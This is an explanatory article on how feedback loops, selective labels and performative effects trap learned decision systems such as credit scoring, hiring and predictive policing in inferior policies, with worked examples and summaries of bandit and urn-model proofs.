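# How Feedback Loops Trap Learned Decision Systems in Inferior Policies

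## What it means for a learned decision system to be stuck

A learned decision system makes decisions about people or cases using a statistical model fitted to past records. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to shortlist job applicants, and police forces to decide where to send patrols. The organisation running the system usually refits the model periodically, and the new records come largely from the system's own earlier decisions. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Refitting can then settle on a way of deciding that looks best on all the data the organisation holds, even though a better one exists and new data will never reveal it. Researchers in machine learning, statistics, economics and psychology have studied this problem under names including feedback loops, selective labels, performative prediction and learning traps.

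### From records to decisions and back

Most such systems share a simple structure, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes in general terms. The organisation knows some characteristics of each person, called features, such as income, existing debts and years in the same job. A model uses these features to predict something nobody knows yet, for example that an applicant has an 85% chance of repaying a loan. A rule, called the policy, then turns the prediction into a decision. In the simplest case, it compares the prediction with a threshold, as in "lend if predicted repayment is at least 80%". Together, the model and the policy determine which applicants the lender accepts.

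Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its predictions fit the outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. Retraining does the same with newer cases. A feedback loop exists when the system's decisions shape those newer cases. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, describes one turn of the loop in credit scoring: the current model selects applicants to approve, the lender observes repayment only for them, and the next model learns from these filtered records.

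Recorded outcomes, or labels, that exist only for accepted cases are called selective labels. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications for consumer credit at a German bank, which accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 would have defaulted. Because the bank turned down the people it judged most likely to default, the accepted applicants are a poor guide to the rest. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the same gap affects evaluation, since anyone testing a replacement for the current system has to use data that the current system's decisions produced.

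### A lender and two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender gains 1 on each loan that is repaid and loses 4 on each default. If a share *p* of borrowers repay, the average profit per loan is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4. The lender breaks even at *p* = 0.8, so it lends to any group whose predicted repayment rate is at least 80%. Its applicants come from two groups, A and B, and it cannot distinguish between applicants in the same group. The true repayment rates are 85% for A and 90% for B. The lender would therefore profit most by lending to both groups, earning an average of 0.25 per loan to A and 0.5 per loan to B.

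The lender does not know these rates, so it estimates each one as the share of past loans the group repaid. It has long experience with A, so its estimate for A is close to 85%. It starts with ten loans to B. On average nine of the ten borrowers repay, but there is about a 7% chance that seven or fewer do. Suppose seven repay. The lender now estimates B's rate at 70%, expects to lose 0.5 per loan, and stops lending to B.

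After that the estimate never changes. Each time the lender retrains, its records contain more loans to A and the same ten loans to B. Checking its own books does not reveal the problem, because it predicts that 85% of its current borrowers will repay and about 85% do. Meanwhile it turns away the customers on whom it would earn twice as much. The lender is trapped in the sense that a better policy exists, but retraining on its own data does not lead it away from its current one. In this example "better" means more profitable for the lender, so the trap does not come from a conflict between profit and fairness, and both the lender and group B lose by it. Psychologists describe a closely related problem in people, the "learning trap", which *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience.

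The lender is a greedy learner, meaning that it always takes the option its current estimates rate highest and never tries another in order to learn. Its estimates (A repays 85% of the time, B 70%) are a decoy, a false account that makes an inferior option look best and that data from that option can never refute. The lender can escape through exploration, which means choosing an option partly for the information its outcome will give. Ten further loans to B would on average bring the estimate back up to 80%. The lender would expect those ten loans to cost it 5, but they would in fact earn it 5.

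More early loans would have made this error less likely. If the lender had started with 100 loans to B, an estimate below 80% would have required at least 21 defaults instead of the expected ten, which has a chance of under 0.1%. (Both chances assume that the lender checks its estimate once, at the end of the trial. A lender that re-estimates after every loan runs a somewhat higher risk, since eight repayments in ten followed by one default also push the estimate under the threshold.) A group with few applicants supplies few early loans, so a run of defaults is more likely to make the lender underestimate it. *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity* (Rich and Gureckis, 2019) lists small datasets and learning from the results of one's own decisions as separate causes of bias, in people as well as machines. Both affect this lender, whose error comes from a small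 sample and persists because it stopped lending to B.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) uses a model of hiring to show a further disadvantage that small groups can have. Two groups are equally skilled, and firms learn from past hires how to predict skill. When each group sends one candidate for every vacancy, firms still occasionally hire from an undervalued group because the rival candidate is sometimes weak, and these hires correct their estimate of the group's skill. When the majority sends many candidates, at least one usually looks good enough to be hired instead, and there is a real chance that firms never hire from the minority again.

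A system can get stuck because of a wrong initial belief as well as bad luck with early cases. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a bank that initially overestimates how much the returns on loans to a minority vary. Average returns are the same for the minority and the majority, but a cap on the risk of large losses keeps the bank from lending to the minority, so it never gets the repayment data that would correct its estimate.

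### Why low estimates last and high ones do not

A lender can also overestimate a group's repayment rate by chance. If only 70% of group C repay, nine or more of its first ten borrowers will still repay about 15% of the time. Suppose nine do. The lender keeps lending to C and loses money, but the new loans add evidence that its estimate is too high. After twenty more loans, the overall repayment rate would average about 77%, which is below the threshold. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the lender keeps making loans, whereas one that is too low stops the loans that could correct it.

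Psychologists call this asymmetry the "hot stove effect." *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates it with restaurants. People return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a poor meal, so they are more likely to discover that they overrated a restaurant than that they underrated one.

The bias can appear even when the learner does not avoid an option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of the two payoffs is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation and falls below zero 58.7% of the time, even though the payoffs were drawn fairly and the learner simply averaged them. This happens because the later draws dilute a positive first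 average more than a negative one. Ten more draws shrink a first average of 1 to an expected 1/6, while one more draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3.

More careful statistics do not entirely remove the effect. Denrell also examines Bayesian learners, who start with a correct idea of how payoffs vary across options and weigh each new observation by the rules of probability. Their estimates are right on average, but if they sample more of what looks good, and payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of them end up with an estimate below the average across all options. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove a result that applies to many procedures. When data collection favours whatever has done well so far and meets one further technical condition, the recorded average of every option is,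 in expectation, at or below its true value.

In Denrell's example, the bias fades as samples accumulate because the learner keeps sampling a little even after disappointing results. A threshold like the lender's stops sampling entirely, which makes the bias permanent.

### Three problems called a "local optimum"

People often describe a stuck system as being in a local optimum, a phrase that covers three different problems.

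The most familiar way to get stuck arises within a single training run. The loss measures a model's prediction error on a fixed set of data, and plotting it against the model's parameters gives a surface with hills and valleys. A training procedure that always moves downhill can stop in a valley that is not the deepest. Engineers can restart from another point or change the procedure, using the same data. This problem does not involve feedback, and the lender does not have it. The lender's estimate of 70% is the best possible fit to seven repayments in ten, and better training on those ten loans would produce the same estimate.

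The lender is stuck because it lacks data. Its policy is the best of those it can compare using its records, and only outcomes from applicants it now refuses could show that another policy is better.

A policy can also sustain itself through its effect on the world, even when no data are missing. In a variant of the lending example that leaves out group A, the lender charges extra interest to any group whose predicted repayment rate is under 85%. This raises its gain on a repaid loan from 1 to 1.5, but the larger instalments reduce repayment in group B from 90% to 80%. If the lender begins with a mistaken prediction of 80%, it charges B the higher price, and 80% repay. The lender has the outcome of every loan, and the outcomes match the prediction. The surcharge even looks prudent, because it yields a profit of 0.4 per loan, whereas the standard price would yield nothing if 80% repaid. But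 at the standard price 90% would have repaid, and the lender would have earned 0.5 per loan. More loans at the higher price would again show about 80% repayment, so the lender would have to change the price to discover its mistake.

A performative effect is a change in people or outcomes caused by the use of a prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that this effect can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers there, which makes the forecast wrong.

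Repeated retraining means repeatedly fitting a model to the data produced under the previous one and deploying it. A stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest prediction error when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. For the lender with two prices, predictions of 80% and 90% are both stable points. The 90% prediction is the performative optimum because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. Its average squared error is 0.09, against 0.16 for the 80% prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model.

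Performative effects on repayment occur in practice. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a rule under which several credit inquiries within 14 days count as one. An extra counted inquiry lowers a consumer's score by five points on average, while the credit report itself stays the same. The lower score raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among consumers who already had negative marks on their records, but had no effect on default among those with clean records. The effect therefore depends heavily on whom the prediction is about.

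### Five kinds of feedback loop

Decisions can feed back into a system at several points. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops by the component that the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | What could sustain a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or takes part | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Missing data: the people who left supply no more records |
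| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only on loans it granted | Missing data: refused applicants have no outcomes |
| Individual | What a person is actually like | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | Effect on the world: people come to match the prediction |
| Feature | A person's measured characteristics | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Effect on the world: refused applicants never get the chance to raise their scores |
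| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Effect on the world: the price brings about the forecast default |

The last column applies the distinction between missing data and performative effects to their scheme, and on that reading all five loops can produce a trap. Several loops can operate at once. For example, a loan decision may change the borrower's finances and credit score, the chance of default, the lender's training data and who applies next time.

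Some feedback loops correct errors instead of trapping the system. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with two groups of users. In one run, the initial measurements understated one group's interest in an item. A feature loop removed this bias because each round of recommendations supplied new, accurate information about what the users liked. In another run, with a model loop, prediction errors vanished quickly for the group with more interest in the item and much more slowly for the other. They eventually vanished for the second group because noise in the measurements lifted a few of its members over the threshold, and their clicks provided data that improved the model's predictions for the rest. The noise therefore served as unplanned exploration. This doesn't happen for the lender, because it treats everyone in group B alike.

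In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 and stayed at about that level. A lasting imbalance like this is a trap only if another policy would do better, which depends on how performance is measured. The outcome may be acceptable if the platform measures clicks, but not if it aims to serve both groups.

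A proof can establish that a trap must arise, or that it cannot, whenever the proof's assumptions hold. A simulation can show how often traps arise and how severe they are under settings the researcher chose. A laboratory experiment can establish whether people or language models fall into a trap when the experimenter knows which option is better. Only a field study can show that a system in use has fallen into one, and researchers usually have to work without the outcomes that the system failed to record.

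## Proofs about systems that see outcomes only for the options they choose

The lender that stopped lending to group B after ten loans faced a small case of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round a learner chooses one option, known as an arm, and sees only that arm's payoff. Each arm has a fixed average payoff, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Researchers score a learner by its regret: the total payoff it would have collected by always choosing the best arm, minus the total it did collect. If the learner settles on the best arm, its regret per round falls towards zero. If it is permanently trapped on a worse arm, it loses the same amount on average in every later round, so its regret grows in proportion to time, which theorists call linear regret.

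In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information before each choice, such as an applicant's income. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) models lending this way. Each applicant is a round, the two arms are "accept" and "reject", and the lender knows in advance that rejecting gives a reward of zero. Selective labels follow because a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Hiring also fits this framework, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) models a hiring platform as a greedy learner that shows recruiters the candidates it currently rates best.

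### How a greedy learner fails when its options are unrelated

In a textbook example of the simplest failure, a lender can make one loan per round, either to a group in which 90% repay or to one in which 85% repay, and has made one trial loan to each. With probability 0.1 × 0.85, or 8.5%, the borrower from the better group defaults and the other repays. The better group's observed repayment rate is then 0. The worse group's rate can never fall to 0, because it includes one repayment, so a greedy lender never returns to the better group.

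More trial loans don't necessarily make this harmless. The chance that ten borrowers from the better group all default is one in ten billion, but the better arm can look worse than its rival without failing every time. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a much stronger result for two unrelated arms whose average payoffs are not too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the learner starts with *N* trials of each arm, and the gap between the arms is no more than about 1/√*N*. Then the chance that a greedy learner never again chooses the better arm is at least a constant times 1/√*N*. A hundredfold increase in initial data therefore lowers this guaranteed minimum only tenfold, as long as the gap is small enough. For larger gaps the minimum falls exponentially, since the initial trials then usually show which arm is better.

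The same authors consider people who are not strictly greedy, such as customers choosing between two products based on earlier reviews. Each customer may judge a product by any number within a confidence interval around its average rating, so some can be optimistic and others pessimistic or erratic. Permanent failure still has a positive probability. With any degree of pessimism, the minimum probability of failure is about the same as for greedy choice. Optimism helps, but if everyone's optimism has a fixed limit, all customers may still stay with the worse product for good. Standard bandit algorithms avoid this by becoming more optimistic about rarely tried options as the number of rounds grows.

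Users who explore for their own benefit may not explore enough for the group to find the better arm. Someone who wants an AI system to write a CV, for example, may try several prompts and keep the best result, and other users can learn from those attempts. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model users who each make a fixed number of decisions in a row and plan them optimally for themselves. With two arms, success-or-failure payoffs and a small penalty per attempt, the group gets stuck on the worse arm with positive probability, however many decisions each user makes. Later users see all the earlier data, and once an arm looks bad enough, no single user gains by testing it again.

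### Decoys and why they hold a greedy learner

Most learned systems treat their options as related. A credit model assumes, for example, that income affects repayment in a similar way across applicants, so a loan to one person carries information about others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when such assumptions keep a greedy learner from getting stuck on an inferior arm. The paper represents the learner's assumptions as a list of possible payoff functions that includes the true one. Each function assigns an average payoff to every arm. In each round, the greedy learner finds the function with the smallest squared error on its data, then chooses the arm that has the highest average payoff under that function.

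The lender with one loan per round faces true repayment rates of 85% for group A and 90% for group B. If it considers rates of 70%, 85% and 90% possible for each group, in any combination, its list includes the decoy from the original example, "A 85%, B 70%". Slivkins and colleagues formally define a decoy as a function on the list that gives its best arm that arm's true average payoff, when another arm is actually better.

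Now suppose the lender knows that the two rates add up to 175%. Once it learns that 85% of A repay, it can infer that 90% of B do. A problem is called self-identifiable if, for every suboptimal arm, knowing that arm's exact average payoff is enough to conclude that it is suboptimal. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when the truth has no decoy. If a suboptimal arm's payoff leaves open whether the arm is best, then some function on the list matches the truth on that arm and ranks it first, and that function is a decoy.

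Their main theorem is that a greedy learner reliably succeeds if the truth has no decoy and can fail permanently if it has one. For the failure, they assume one initial trial of each arm and payoffs with normally distributed noise, and combine two events:

- The initial trials of all the other arms happen to land close to the values that the decoy gives them. In the example, the trial of B makes 70% look like the best guess.
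- The running average of the decoy arm stays close to its true value in every later round.

"Close" means within half the function gap, which is the smallest amount by which the decoy differs from any other function on the list, on an arm where the two disagree. When both events happen, the decoy fits the data best in every round, so the learner keeps choosing the decoy arm and never observes the other arms again. The initial trials can fall close to the decoy's values because noise can produce any value. The running average becomes steadier as data accumulate, so if it starts close, it has a positive chance of staying close forever. The two events are independent because they concern different arms, so the probability that both occur is the product of two positive numbers and is therefore positive.

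If there is no decoy, the greedy learner stops choosing a suboptimal arm after roughly *K*/Γ² trials of it, where *K* is the number of arms and Γ is the function gap of the truth. By then, the arm's average is precise enough to single out its true value on the list, and by self-identifiability the learner can tell from that value that the arm is suboptimal. The learner's regret therefore grows at most logarithmically with time.

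A greedy learner succeeds reliably only on problems where almost any sensible learner would, so its success owes little to greedy choice. Slivkins and colleagues show that any learner does well on these problems if it stops choosing an arm once its data have established, with high confidence, both the arm's payoff and that the arm is suboptimal. This condition is mild, because choosing such an arm would bring neither new information nor the best available payoff.

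### How likely the failure is

The theorem guarantees a positive probability of failure, but the guaranteed minimum can be tiny. It has the form e^(−*cK*/Γ²), where Γ is now the function gap of the decoy and *c* is an uncalculated constant. In the example there are two arms and the gap is 0.05, so *K*/Γ² is 800. If *c* were 1, the minimum would be about 10^(−347), which is too small to matter to a lender. The actual probability can be far higher than this lower bound, and the lender that judged group B on ten loans had a 7% chance of error. The authors say that the failure probability may be very small and that finding good constants for arbitrary assumptions looks difficult.

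The theorem's success result guarantees low regret whatever data the learner starts with, but its failure result establishes linear regret only for a particular amount of initial data, here one trial per arm. (A more general version, which covers outcomes such as "repaid" or "defaulted", uses a larger fixed number of trials.) A bank with decades of records on every kind of applicant may therefore have a decoy and still face almost no risk from it. For unrelated options, the 2023 bound partly addresses this limitation because it allows any large amount of initial data. For most problems with linked options, nobody has a comparable estimate.

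### Problems with decoys, and when varied applicants remove them

Decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues examine several commonly used families of bandit problems, rounding the possible values so that each list of values is finite. In every family without contexts, they find decoys for almost every instance, with exceptions mainly at the edges of the allowed range.

In linear problems, the payoff is a weighted sum of an arm's features. Suppose a lender designs a loan with two features, the term (+1 for long, −1 for short) and a guarantor (+1 for with, −1 for without). If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.3, the best design is (+1, +1), which pays 1.1, while (+1, −1) pays 0.5. The false weights 0.25 and −0.25 also give (+1, −1) a payoff of 0.5, but they make it the best design. A lender that believes the false weights therefore chooses (+1, −1) and receives the payoff it expects.

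The construction is just as easy for a quadratic curve, such as revenue that peaks at one price and falls with the square of the distance from it. Suppose the true peak is 0.6, at a price of 0.5, so a price of 0.4 earns 0.6 − 0.1² = 0.59. A curve of the same shape that peaks at 0.59, at a price of 0.4, is then a decoy, and it costs the seller only 0.01 per round. A curve that peaks at 0.44, at a price of 0.1, is also a decoy, but it costs the seller 0.16 per round. We therefore can't infer much about the size of the loss from the existence of a decoy.

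The paper also considers Lipschitz problems, in which the learner assumes only that similar arms have similar payoffs. Almost any suboptimal arm can then serve as a decoy arm, because this assumption allows payoffs to peak there and slope away on all sides.

Contexts can change this result. If payoffs are a weighted sum of features and the cases that arrive vary enough, a greedy learner explores without trying to. Enough variation means that each arm's possible feature vectors span the whole space and vary independently of the other arms' vectors. The cases the learner handles then determine every weight, whatever policy it follows, so there are no decoys. Even slight variation around one typical case is enough, although learning is slower when the variation is small. Decoys can reappear when contexts are low-dimensional. If only one arm has a certain feature, and the learner wrongly believes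 that this feature lowers the payoff, it avoids that arm and never corrects the belief.

Escaping an inferior policy appears to require both varied cases and a model with a few parameters that apply to everyone. Variety alone is not enough in Lipschitz problems with contexts, where decoys again exist for almost all instances because data about one kind of case do not determine outcomes for distant kinds.

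Lending does not meet the condition as it stands. Refusing an applicant always pays zero, so the lender learns nothing about the weights from refusals and has to learn them all from the people it accepts. If accepted applicants differ in every relevant respect and the linear model is right, the lender can still work out the prospects of those it refuses. But it learns nothing about the weight of a characteristic if it refuses everyone who has it, as the first lender refused all of group B. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that it is difficult in practice to verify whether contexts are diverse enough. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its varied applicants protect it.

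### Retraining on accepted cases when the world stays fixed

Bandit theorems measure lost payoff. Related work on selective labels examines what happens to the model when an organisation refits it only to accepted cases. According to *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020), the model may never correct its mistaken refusals, no matter how long feedback continues.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example with two kinds of applicants in which the damage is as large as possible. Their paper is about populations that react to predictions, but in this example nobody reacts and the distribution of applicants never changes.

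Each applicant has one feature, *x*, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. All applicants would repay. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum *B*. It gives each applicant the score θ*x* and estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)). The lender accepts everyone whose score is at least 0 and fits θ by minimising log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

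If the system saw everyone's outcomes, the average loss would be 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)). This loss rises with θ throughout the allowed range, because raising θ worsens the predictions for the 90% and improves them only for the 10%. The best model is therefore θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone and accepts them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. Applicants with *x* = −1 get a negative score, so the lender accepts only those with *x* = 1, who all repay. On these records the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so retraining sets θ to its maximum, *B*. After one retraining, the model is as far from the right one as the allowed range permits, and further retraining leaves it there.

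If *B* is 5, the model looks nearly perfect in the lender's own records, with an average loss of about 0.007 on accepted applicants. On the whole population its average loss is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0. The model gives the refused 90% a repayment chance of 0.7%, though all of them would repay. A lender that started at exactly 0 would accept everyone, see all the outcomes and stay at 0, so the result depends entirely on the starting model.

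The example was designed to produce the maximum gap, and it is artificial in one respect. Everyone in it repays, but no allowed model can represent this, because θ cannot be negative and the model has no term for the general level of repayment. The example proves that the size of the model class is the only general limit on how far selective labels can mislead retraining, but it doesn't show how large the error usually is. It also shows that convergence guarantees for full data do not carry over to selective labels. The loss satisfies the usual smoothness and curvature conditions, and retraining on full data would reach the right model at once from any start. The paper also proposes a more cautious form of retraining, which belongs with the methods for leaving a trap.

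### Fixed thresholds

According to Wei's *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), the most common approach is to apply a threshold to a model's predictions and update the model only on accepted people. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a sequence of such policies can find the best one. In its set-up, a repaid loan earns 1 − *c*, a default loses *c*, and a refusal earns nothing, so the best policy accepts people whose true chance of repayment is at least *c*. With *c* = 0.8, these are the first lender's gains and losses divided by five. The paper also allows a penalty for treating two groups differently.

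Suppose the initial policy refuses some applicants who would be worth accepting. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, among the models that then do best on the observed records, at least one leads to a worse policy than the best available. This happens because profit on past borrowers does not depend on a model's predictions about people who never borrowed, so a model that keeps refusing them can tie for the best score. The records cannot rule out such a model, but a lender might still pick a better one from among those tied.

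The paper also includes a theorem about repeated updates. An update is non-exploring if it accepts nobody whom the previous policy refused. A lender that starts out too strict and makes only non-exploring updates can never reach the best policy. The theorem allows for occasional exceptions. If each update has at most a 0.1% chance of accepting someone previously refused, there is at least about a 90% chance that the lender still hasn't found the best policy after 100 updates.

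How much this matters depends on whether real updates are non-exploring. Kilbertus and colleagues point to algorithms that change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If the model predicts every accepted case correctly, these algorithms leave it unchanged. But loan repayment is rarely so predictable, and correcting the model's errors may well lower its threshold. Many models also extrapolate. A logistic regression fitted to borrowers with high credit scores produces predictions for low scores too, and the lender may act on them.

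The paper simulates a new bank that uses FICO scores, a widely used American credit score, and needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank first lends only above some cut-off, then fits a logistic regression to the repayments and lends wherever predicted repayment exceeds 70%. The simulation draws 10,000 scores for each cut-off, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result. Initial cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless policies, while more lenient ones could lead to nearly optimal decisions. A threshold can therefore work well if the bank initially accepts enough risky borrowers for the model to learn how repayment changes with the score. The proofs establish only that the records don't guarantee this. Giving every applicant some chance of acceptance does restore a guarantee, but it has a drawback that methods for escaping inferior policies have to take into account.

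### Patrols as draws from an urn

Police records are similarly selective because officers discover crimes only where they patrol. Lum and Isaac had found in a simulation of Oakland that a predictive system kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) set out to prove why this happens, using a model simple enough to solve.

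One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn represents the past record, with one red ball for each recorded crime in A and one black ball for each in B. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area, so an area with 60% of recorded crimes has a 60% chance of a visit. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

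Suppose first that a visit has the same chance of finding a crime in both areas. When 60% of the balls are red, 60% of visits go to A, and on average 60% of the new balls are red. The same holds for any other share, so the urn has no tendency to move towards an equal split. This is a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, except that it grows only on days when the officer finds something. Its long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Ensign and colleagues take this result from Renlund's *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010).

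The long-run patrol share is thus random, and its distribution depends on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with six red and four black, area A's share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 60 red and 40 black, the average is the same, but the standard deviation falls to about 5 points. A large historical record therefore makes the outcome more predictable by preserving the record's imbalance.

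Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime with probability 10%, and a visit to B with probability 11%. If the urn is evenly split, A supplies 0.10/(0.10 + 0.11), or 47.6%, of new balls. This is A's true share of crime, but the urn does not stay there. When 47.6% of the balls are red, A gets fewer visits as well as fewer crimes per visit, so it supplies only 45.2% of new balls. At every share between 0 and 100%, A's share of new balls is lower than its share of existing ones. A's share can therefore settle only at 0 or 100%, and by Renlund's theorem it converges to 0 with probability 1. A difference of one percentage point in the crime rates thus leads the officer to spend all patrols in B in the long run.

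Convergence can be very slow, however. If we ignore chance fluctuations, the number of black balls in this urn grows in proportion to the number of red balls raised to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with ten of each and the officer makes one visit a day, A's share takes about 37 years to fall from 50% to 40%, and nearly 800 years to fall to a third. Over any realistic period, luck in the early draws matters more than the difference in crime rates. More visits per day speed up the process, as do bigger differences in crime, which speed it up a great deal, while a larger starting record slows it down. Systems that discard old records may behave differently, and Ensign and colleagues know of no theorem for an urn that loses balls over time.

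### Adding reports from residents

Residents also report crimes, and they do so wherever the officer happens to be. To include these, Ensign and colleagues give reports a weight *w* and discoveries a weight 1 − *w*. They assume that both reports and discoveries occur at the true crime rates, a and b for the two areas. If A's share of the urn is *x*, the expected daily additions are

- for A: (1 − *w*)*x*a + *w*a
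- for B: (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)b + *w*b

The urn settles where A's share of the additions equals *x*. Rearranging that condition gives the quadratic

(1 − *w*)(b − a)*x*² − [(1 − *w*)(b − a) + *w*(a + b)]*x* + *w*a = 0,

of which the smaller root is the long-run share when b is larger than a. For rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the equation is 0.005*x*² − 0.11*x* + 0.05 = 0, and *x* is 46.4%. With one-tenth weight on reports it is 0.009*x*² − 0.03*x* + 0.01 = 0, and *x* is 37.6%. The table adds other weights and a case in which B has twice as much crime as A.

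| Weight on residents' reports | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (equals the true share of crime) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If reports have any positive weight, A keeps some patrols, and the starting counts no longer affect the long-run share. If the two areas have equal crime, the share goes to exactly 50%. The remaining error is small when reports carry half the weight and crime rates are close. It grows as the rates diverge, which is when a department has most reason to treat the areas differently.

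This reassurance depends on residents reporting crime equally well everywhere. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and acknowledge considerable evidence against it. Suppose reports and discoveries have equal weight, but residents of B report only half of the crime there. The same method then gives A 63% of patrols, even though A has less crime than B. Most of the error comes from the reports, and the feedback from discoveries slightly reduces it.

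### Whether the urn is really trapped

Whether the urn's behaviour is a failure also depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive patrols in proportion to its crime. Medical statisticians have studied much the same urn because they want patients to be concentrated on the better treatment. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (2009) considers a clinical trial that assigns patients by drawing balls and adds balls according to how well each treatment works. The share of patients on the better treatment tends to 100%, which the paper treats as the design's chief merit. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) studies the same behaviour with more than two treatments, so the all-or-nothing outcome also occurs when there are more than two options.

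A department that wanted to discover as many crimes as possible per visit would also send every patrol to B. The urn reaches that department's best policy, though slowly. If crime rates are equal, every way of dividing patrols discovers the same number of crimes, so none is worse than another. By the definition of a trap used here, the basic urn is trapped only if proportional patrols are the better policy.

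Ensign and colleagues defend their goal of patrolling in proportion to crime by imagining a city with exactly enough officers to stop all crime, where this allocation would stop all of it. That example fits their model poorly, because the model has a single officer whose visits do not reduce crime. If patrols did deter crime, discoveries in B would fall as patrols concentrated there, and the urn would start sending the officer back to A. Fairness is a better argument for their goal, since it is hard to justify subjecting the residents of one area to every patrol because its crime rate is one point higher. Concentrating patrols in B would also make the records a misleading measure of crime, since almost all recorded crime would eventually come from there.

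A small change to the model traps the department under either goal. Ensign and colleagues draw the officer's destination at random, but they describe PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles and other cities, as sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime. Suppose the department always visits the area with more balls, and starts with six for A and four for B. The officer goes to A on the first day and every day after that, because only A's count can grow. The department never records B's higher crime rate, and it neither divides its patrols in proportion to crime nor discovers as many crimes as it could. Random draws keep the officer visiting both areas for a long time, which is a form of exploration.

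## Proofs about models that change the outcomes they predict

Unlike selective labels, performative effects can trap an organisation that records every outcome. Suppose a school estimates each student's risk of dropping out, and teachers who see a high estimate expect less of the student and give less encouragement. The school eventually learns whether each student graduated, so its records are complete, but they describe students whom the predictions have already affected.

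Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the mathematical theory of such systems in *Performative Prediction* (2020). (The later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of its authors, has the same main title.)

### The distribution map and two meanings of "best"

The theory starts from a distribution map, which assigns to each model with parameters θ the distribution D(θ) of people's features and outcomes that would result from deploying it. The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, regardless of which models came before. The organisation does not know the map and can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ.

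Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the loss of model θ on a case *z*. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this risk because they determine both the predictions and the data. The performative optimum minimises the risk, while a stable point only has to be the best fit to the data it produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that an organisation can verify a stable point from the data of a single deployment. To verify an optimum, it would have to know how every other model would perform on the data produced by its own deployment.

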